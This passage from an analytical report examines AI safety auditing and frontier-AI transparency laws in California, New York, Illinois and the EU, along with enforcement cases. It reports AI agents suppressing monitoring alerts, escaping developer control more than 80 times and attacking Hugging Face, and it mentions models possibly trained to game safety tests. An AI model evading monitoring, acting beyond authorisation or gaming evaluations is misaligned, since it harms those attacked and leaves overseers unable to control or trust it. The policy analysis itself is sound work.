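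The criticism about social ties is fair but harder to act on. The field is small, and a rule against reviewers with friends at an AI company would exclude many of the people able to do the work. METR's published record also counts in its favour. It agreed that the risk was low, but it also told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, even though Anthropic controlled its access. A more lenient reviewer would probably have left out that criticism.

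Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all their financial relationships and wait for a set period before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the client.

Financial auditing has the same problem, because listed companies pay the firms that check their accounts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from the company before it collapsed in 2001. The United States responded by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to their audit clients and by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Companies still pay their auditors, which suggests that client payment can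 be tolerable when someone else supervises the auditor, but does not show that it is harmless.

### Too few auditors and too little time

METR had lacked the capacity to test GPT-5.5. Its autumn study of Anthropic covered one subject at one company and took about 11 weeks. At that pace, a team could complete four studies a year. Covering each of the three dangers in Anthropic's risk report at all nine companies in the AI Safety Index would take 27 studies, or about seven teams working for a year. The Illinois rule will add to the demand from 2028.

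Brundage and colleagues want a programme that accredits auditors at several levels, and suggest that small specialist groups work together on subjects none of them could cover alone. They also want companies to automate routine checks where possible. Large consulting firms could supply staff faster, but they are also the most likely to have other business with AI companies, so excluding them to avoid conflicts of interest would make the shortage of auditors worse.

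Even a well-staffed audit can be out of date when it appears. Anthropic's August report covered its models up to July 15. METR published its misalignment review 97 days later and its automated research review 113 days later. Google, by comparison, replaced Gemini 4 Argon after 48 days. METR judged the risk low because the models' abilities were limited, a conclusion that a stronger model can overturn.

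Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that a finding lapse when one of its assumptions fails. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and automated monitoring would detect changes between reviews.

In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR says it prefers regular reviews of a whole company to a separate review of each model at launch. Company-wide reviews also cover models that never go on sale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that staff use inside the companies. The pilot covered February 16 to March 16.

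A customer deciding whether to trust a model that came out last week still needs the company's own card and short external tests. A periodic audit only helps the customer judge how far to trust the company that wrote the card.

### Whether safety claims are precise enough to audit

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. An accountant can check whether a company had $3 million in the bank on a given date, but there is no comparable method for checking whether a model might one day try to undermine human control. Companies may also have trained their models to do well on the tests that are supposed to measure this.

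Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then form their own opinions, rival companies could copy methods that work, and the public could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. METR tried to follow this approach in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, though it did not publish its prompts or code.

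Cotra's argument applies well to predictions about catastrophe, but less well to many of the ordinary facts in a system card. An auditor with access to records can already check whether a company tested the version it released, how many days staff had to study the results, whether anyone objected, and whether the company repeated a test until it got a better score. These checks don't require a settled science of AI risk. They would also fit an audit in Illinois of whether a company kept its own promises.

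For the larger claims, a reviewer can still report, as METR did in October, that the conclusion is probably right but the evidence for it is inadequate. This is expert judgement rather than verification. Calling it an audit may lead readers to overestimate what the reviewer has proved.

### Who checks the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. In the meantime, they want companies, insurers and charities to pay for published studies of how good the existing audits are.

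Inspectors of financial audits can compare an auditor's work with detailed accounting rules and with standards for collecting evidence, but a new body inspecting AI audits would have to enforce standards that mostly don't exist yet. If it wrote them too early, auditors might spend their time on an outdated checklist. Brundage and colleagues list this among their most urgent concerns.

Cotra's approach would let scientists do some of the checking without a new institution, but it depends on publishing the evidence, and in November Anthropic redacted much of what METR had seen. A supervisory body with the right to read the unredacted files could check METR's judgement without making the details public. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable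 control over what those auditors can see and publish.

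## What the law requires and how it is enforced

The White House accord carries no penalty, but several governments have now made similar promises legally binding. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect a year later, and the European Union has its AI Act.

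### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or "substantially modified" model. The report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, none of which concerns safety tests. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

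The safety duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Its transparency report must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its safety framework.

A system card that contains this information is enough. The company must also publish the framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change, with the reason for it, within 30 days.

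"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade control. A company can therefore comply without covering self-harm, discrimination or false medical advice.

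Under SB 53, companies can no longer rely on two of the arguments they used in 2025. A company must publish the required disclosures when it makes a model available for others to use, even if it calls the model "experimental". The law also defines "frontier" by a fixed number of training operations, so a company can't exempt a model by releasing a stronger one beside it, as OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1 allowed.

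However, it isn't always clear when the law requires a report. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as release. Google gave selected cybersecurity defenders early access to Gemini 4 Carbon partly for use and partly for feedback, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether that was a release. Companies also rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above the threshold. Each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides that a model is "substantially modified", which gives it a lot of control over when an update needs a new report.

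The summaries the law requires don't have to include sample sizes, human baselines, elicitation methods or which version of the model was tested. A company could probably comply with a few sentences on each risk, which would leave readers unable to judge the results.

### Redactions, false statements and fines

A company may redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. This improves on voluntary cards, which often omit details without explanation. But readers still can't check the stated reason, and no one is assigned to routinely compare the redacted and full versions.

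SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban would apply to a company that hid a bad result on biological weapons and claimed its model was safe, but not to one that played down a decline in how its model handles conversations about suicide.

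The attorney general is unlikely to discover a false summary by reading it. SB 53 therefore protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. For example, if such an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

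*California § 22757.15* (Counsel Stack, 2025) allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a company fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine. The clause has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a report missing for a month counts as one violation or many.

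A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. The publicity of a lawsuit and the demand for internal records probably deter companies more than the fine does.

### Who falls outside SB 53

The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model above the threshold and break the law by publishing nothing, yet face no fine under it.

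Companies that build on someone else's model have no duty to publish. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis of New York's nearly identical definitions by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or licenses a model or builds applications on it. This definition excludes most of the agent makers that published no safety results. Most image and video generators probably fall below the computing threshold.

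A model that stays inside the company needs no public report. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. These summaries are exempt from public records requests.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and loosened it in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect in January 2027.

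The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses SB 53's thresholds and requires the same transparency report. It covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It expressly rules out lawsuits by private individuals. As in California, the large fines apply only to large developers, a point the law firm Davis Polk also makes.

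New York's main addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee the law and can write further rules. California's law gives no agency such broad powers. According to Morrison Foerster, the office may add reporting or publication requirements, so it could require the sample sizes and baselines that SB 53 leaves out. Large developers need the office's agreement to send their internal-risk summaries on a different schedule. Developers must report serious incidents to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

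Large developers must also help fund the office and file a statement with it that identifies their owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of up to $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid contributions. The statement contains no test results. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, which will make it easier to see who accepts that the law applies to them.

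New York has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower protections. New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May 2026, would add another way to find false documents by having an outside verifier review large developers each year. The verifier would check whether a developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were justified, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings.

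### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and has rules on publishing the results of the yearly audit. If those results are detailed enough, they will give readers an outsider's account of whether the company did what it promised, which California's law doesn't provide.

In the EU, by contrast, the fullest document goes to a regulator. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. There is no revenue test. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and keep documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

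A company that has signed the Code of Practice sends the AI Office its full model report when it puts the model on the European market, or sends an interim version then and the rest within 15 business days. It has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it doesn't have to publish one for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies.

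| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Safety reporting applies above | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models with a link to New York | 10^25 operations |
| Main public document | Transparency report, by release | Transparency report, by release | Summary of the model report, where needed |
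| Sent to government | Summaries of internal risk | Summaries of internal risk and an ownership statement | Full model report |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum European penalty is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU can also demand information from companies, test their models, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Most outsiders can't read the reports, so they benefit mainly from what the AI Office does with them.

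### A new xAI model and a new DeepSeek model

Suppose xAI releases a new Grok model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and DeepSeek releases a successor to V4 trained with fewer. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and their combined revenue is far above $500 million.

| Law | New xAI model | New DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; transparency report with risk summaries by release | Nothing |
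| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus the ownership statement | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Safety framework; yearly audit from 2028 | Probably nothing |
| EU AI Act | Full model report to the AI Office, since xAI signed the Code's safety chapter | Above 10^25 operations, risk assessment and documentation; below that, mainly a summary of training data and a copyright policy |

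If xAI released another model the way it released Grok 4, which had no card for more than a month, it would break California's SB 53 on the first day. A card like the one for Grok 4.1, published before SB 53 took effect, would meet much of the requirement. But large developers must now report to what extent outside evaluators were involved, and the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing in that card. If xAI had used no outside evaluators, one sentence saying so would probably be enough.

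DeepSeek's position depends on a number that outsiders have to estimate. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 37 billion active parameters and that the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about one-thirtieth of the American threshold but about a third of the European one. A larger successor could therefore be covered in Europe and exempt in California. The thresholds use computing power as a stand-in for danger, and a company that trains efficiently can build a strong model without crossing them.

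If DeepSeek did pass 10^26 operations, releasing the weights would count as deployment, because SB 53's definition includes letting others copy or modify a model. Morrison Foerster points out that the law isn't expressly limited to companies based in California. DeepSeek would then have to publish the basic report, but it would have to summarise its risk assessments only if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million. Collecting a fine from a company in China could be difficult. An American firm that hosts the downloaded model would not be responsible for the missing report.

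The state laws therefore have the least effect on companies that publish little or nothing. They mainly bind the large American developers, which already publish system cards, and stop them from going back to publishing nothing. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, so whether the laws cover its models again depends on how much computing power it used.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

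OpenAI had published a safety report, and the dispute was over whether the company had followed its own framework. The model was the first to reach the framework's "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this level required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report. OpenAI had no definitive test for autonomy, so it used indirect measures, and its internal experts agreed that the model lacked this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public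 rankings of how well models complete tasks on their own. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework's wording was not ambiguous at all.

Calvin's criticism seems partly fair, because OpenAI could have changed the framework before the launch and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it explained the rule in the same report that applied it, which makes it look as if the decision shaped the rule. But if a court accepted that the wording was ambiguous, the state would find it hard to prove a violation. The exception for good-faith statements wouldn't settle the matter, because it doesn't apply to the separate duty to follow the framework.

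California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public SB 53 case followed from the complaint. The complaint still showed how the law can work. The group could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a report. Critics of a company that published neither would have a simpler complaint but much less evidence about its conduct.

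### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August 2026 into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental models. He sent OpenAI a subpoena in late September, when his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on November 16.

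CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, public nuisance and a violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the statutes for those claims but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a plaintiff can use a breach of another statute, possibly including SB 53, to support such a claim. The complaint's opening allegations are close to SB 53's subject, since Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards.

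SB 53's penalty clause provides only for a fine, while the older laws offer other remedies. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Reaching $1 million would take 400 violations at $2,500 each, but a court could find many more if it counted each misleading statement or affected person.

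SB 53's reporting duties are also a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack. One of the models was never released, so no transparency report on it was due. An AI cyberattack that kills nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage counts as a "critical safety incident" only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That might qualify, but incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

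The state also alleges that since the attack, OpenAI has answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It says the company refused to give details of every incident, although it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singles it out for something every major laboratory has faced. No court has ruled on the allegations.

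### Whether a missing document has led to a penalty

As of December 2026, no publicly known enforcement action has been based on a missing model card or transparency report, or on a false statement in one. Bonta's suit comes closest because it relies partly on allegedly misleading safety assurances. But those assurances concern how OpenAI contained and monitored its experiments, and the case doesn't depend on a missing report for a released model.

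Four days before Bonta's suit, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted without permission. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want to halt further development. They can't collect fines under SB 53 because only the attorney general can.

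No fine over a model report had become public in Europe by December 2026 either. The AI Office had been able to impose one for only four months. It can ask companies for documents without announcing it, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that it has been inactive.

The short record may contain no fines because the companies most likely to face one now publish a report for most major models, because some violations are hard for outsiders to see, or because investigations take time. From January 2027, California will release yearly summaries of the incident reports and whistleblower complaints it receives, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Although anonymous, the summaries should at least show whether companies and employees are using the system.

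### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

A court could weaken these laws before anyone is fined under them. AB 2013, another California law, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training data. xAI sued the state in December 2025 to block it. The case is in the federal court for the Central District of California, and xAI also sued Colorado in April 2026 over that state's AI law (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*).

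The trial court refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, xAI argues that forcing it to publish the summary violates its First Amendment right to free speech, that disclosure destroys the value of its trade secrets, and that the law is too vague.

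The free-speech argument matters most for other disclosure laws, and it depends on how strictly the judges examine a rule that makes a company speak. There are three standards:

- Strict scrutiny: the state must have a compelling reason for the rule and choose the least restrictive way to achieve it. Few laws survive this test, and xAI wants the court to apply it, partly because it argues that California is discriminating against its viewpoint.
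- Intermediate scrutiny: the state must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly serve it without going much further than necessary. The trial court used this standard.
- Rational basis: the rule must be reasonably related to a legitimate aim. California wants this standard, which courts have often applied in a similar form when a business must give customers plain facts, as on a food label.

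California says AB 2013 is meant to give consumers accurate information before they buy. That aim would almost certainly be enough under rational basis review, but strict scrutiny would also require the state to explain why nothing less than a published summary would work. Transformer warns that if the court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

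SB 53 may be more vulnerable than AB 2013 to a First Amendment challenge, because an assessment of catastrophic risk is partly opinion while a list of data sources is factual. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California rule that made online businesses report on how their services might harm children, partly because the rule forced them to give opinions on a disputed subject. A developer could make the same objection to a risk report. California could reply that SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and reach its own conclusions, and that preventing mass deaths is a stronger reason to require disclosure than informing consumers.

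The trade-secret argument is easier to answer for SB 53, because the law allows companies to redact trade secrets. A Ninth Circuit ruling would bind only the federal courts in that circuit. Judges in New York or Illinois could disagree, though they would probably give it serious weight.

Ben Rashkovich is senior counsel at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief in July with almost 30 other signatories in support of California. He expects the courts to lean towards the state but fears that repeated requests to suspend such laws could make them start and stop unpredictably. His group has taken a side, so his forecast deserves some caution. The trial court's refusal to suspend AB 2013 is better evidence that xAI faces a difficult case, even under a stricter standard than California wanted.

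### Federal proposals

Congress could also override, or pre-empt, the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes an executive order from President Trump that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and a White House policy framework that calls for pre-empting state rules on AI development.

The three main proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December. They differ in how much the government would learn, and when:

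- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could evaluate models, but state laws and companies' own frameworks would probably still determine most of what the public reads.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A company that failed to provide evidence would risk losing its launch, whereas under SB 53 the attorney general can only sue for a fine afterwards.
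- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see results that a company had left out of its report. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The main weakness of the state reports is that companies select the evidence in them. Government evaluations would give a regulator evidence that the company had not selected, but customers and independent researchers would benefit directly only if the regulator published its findings.
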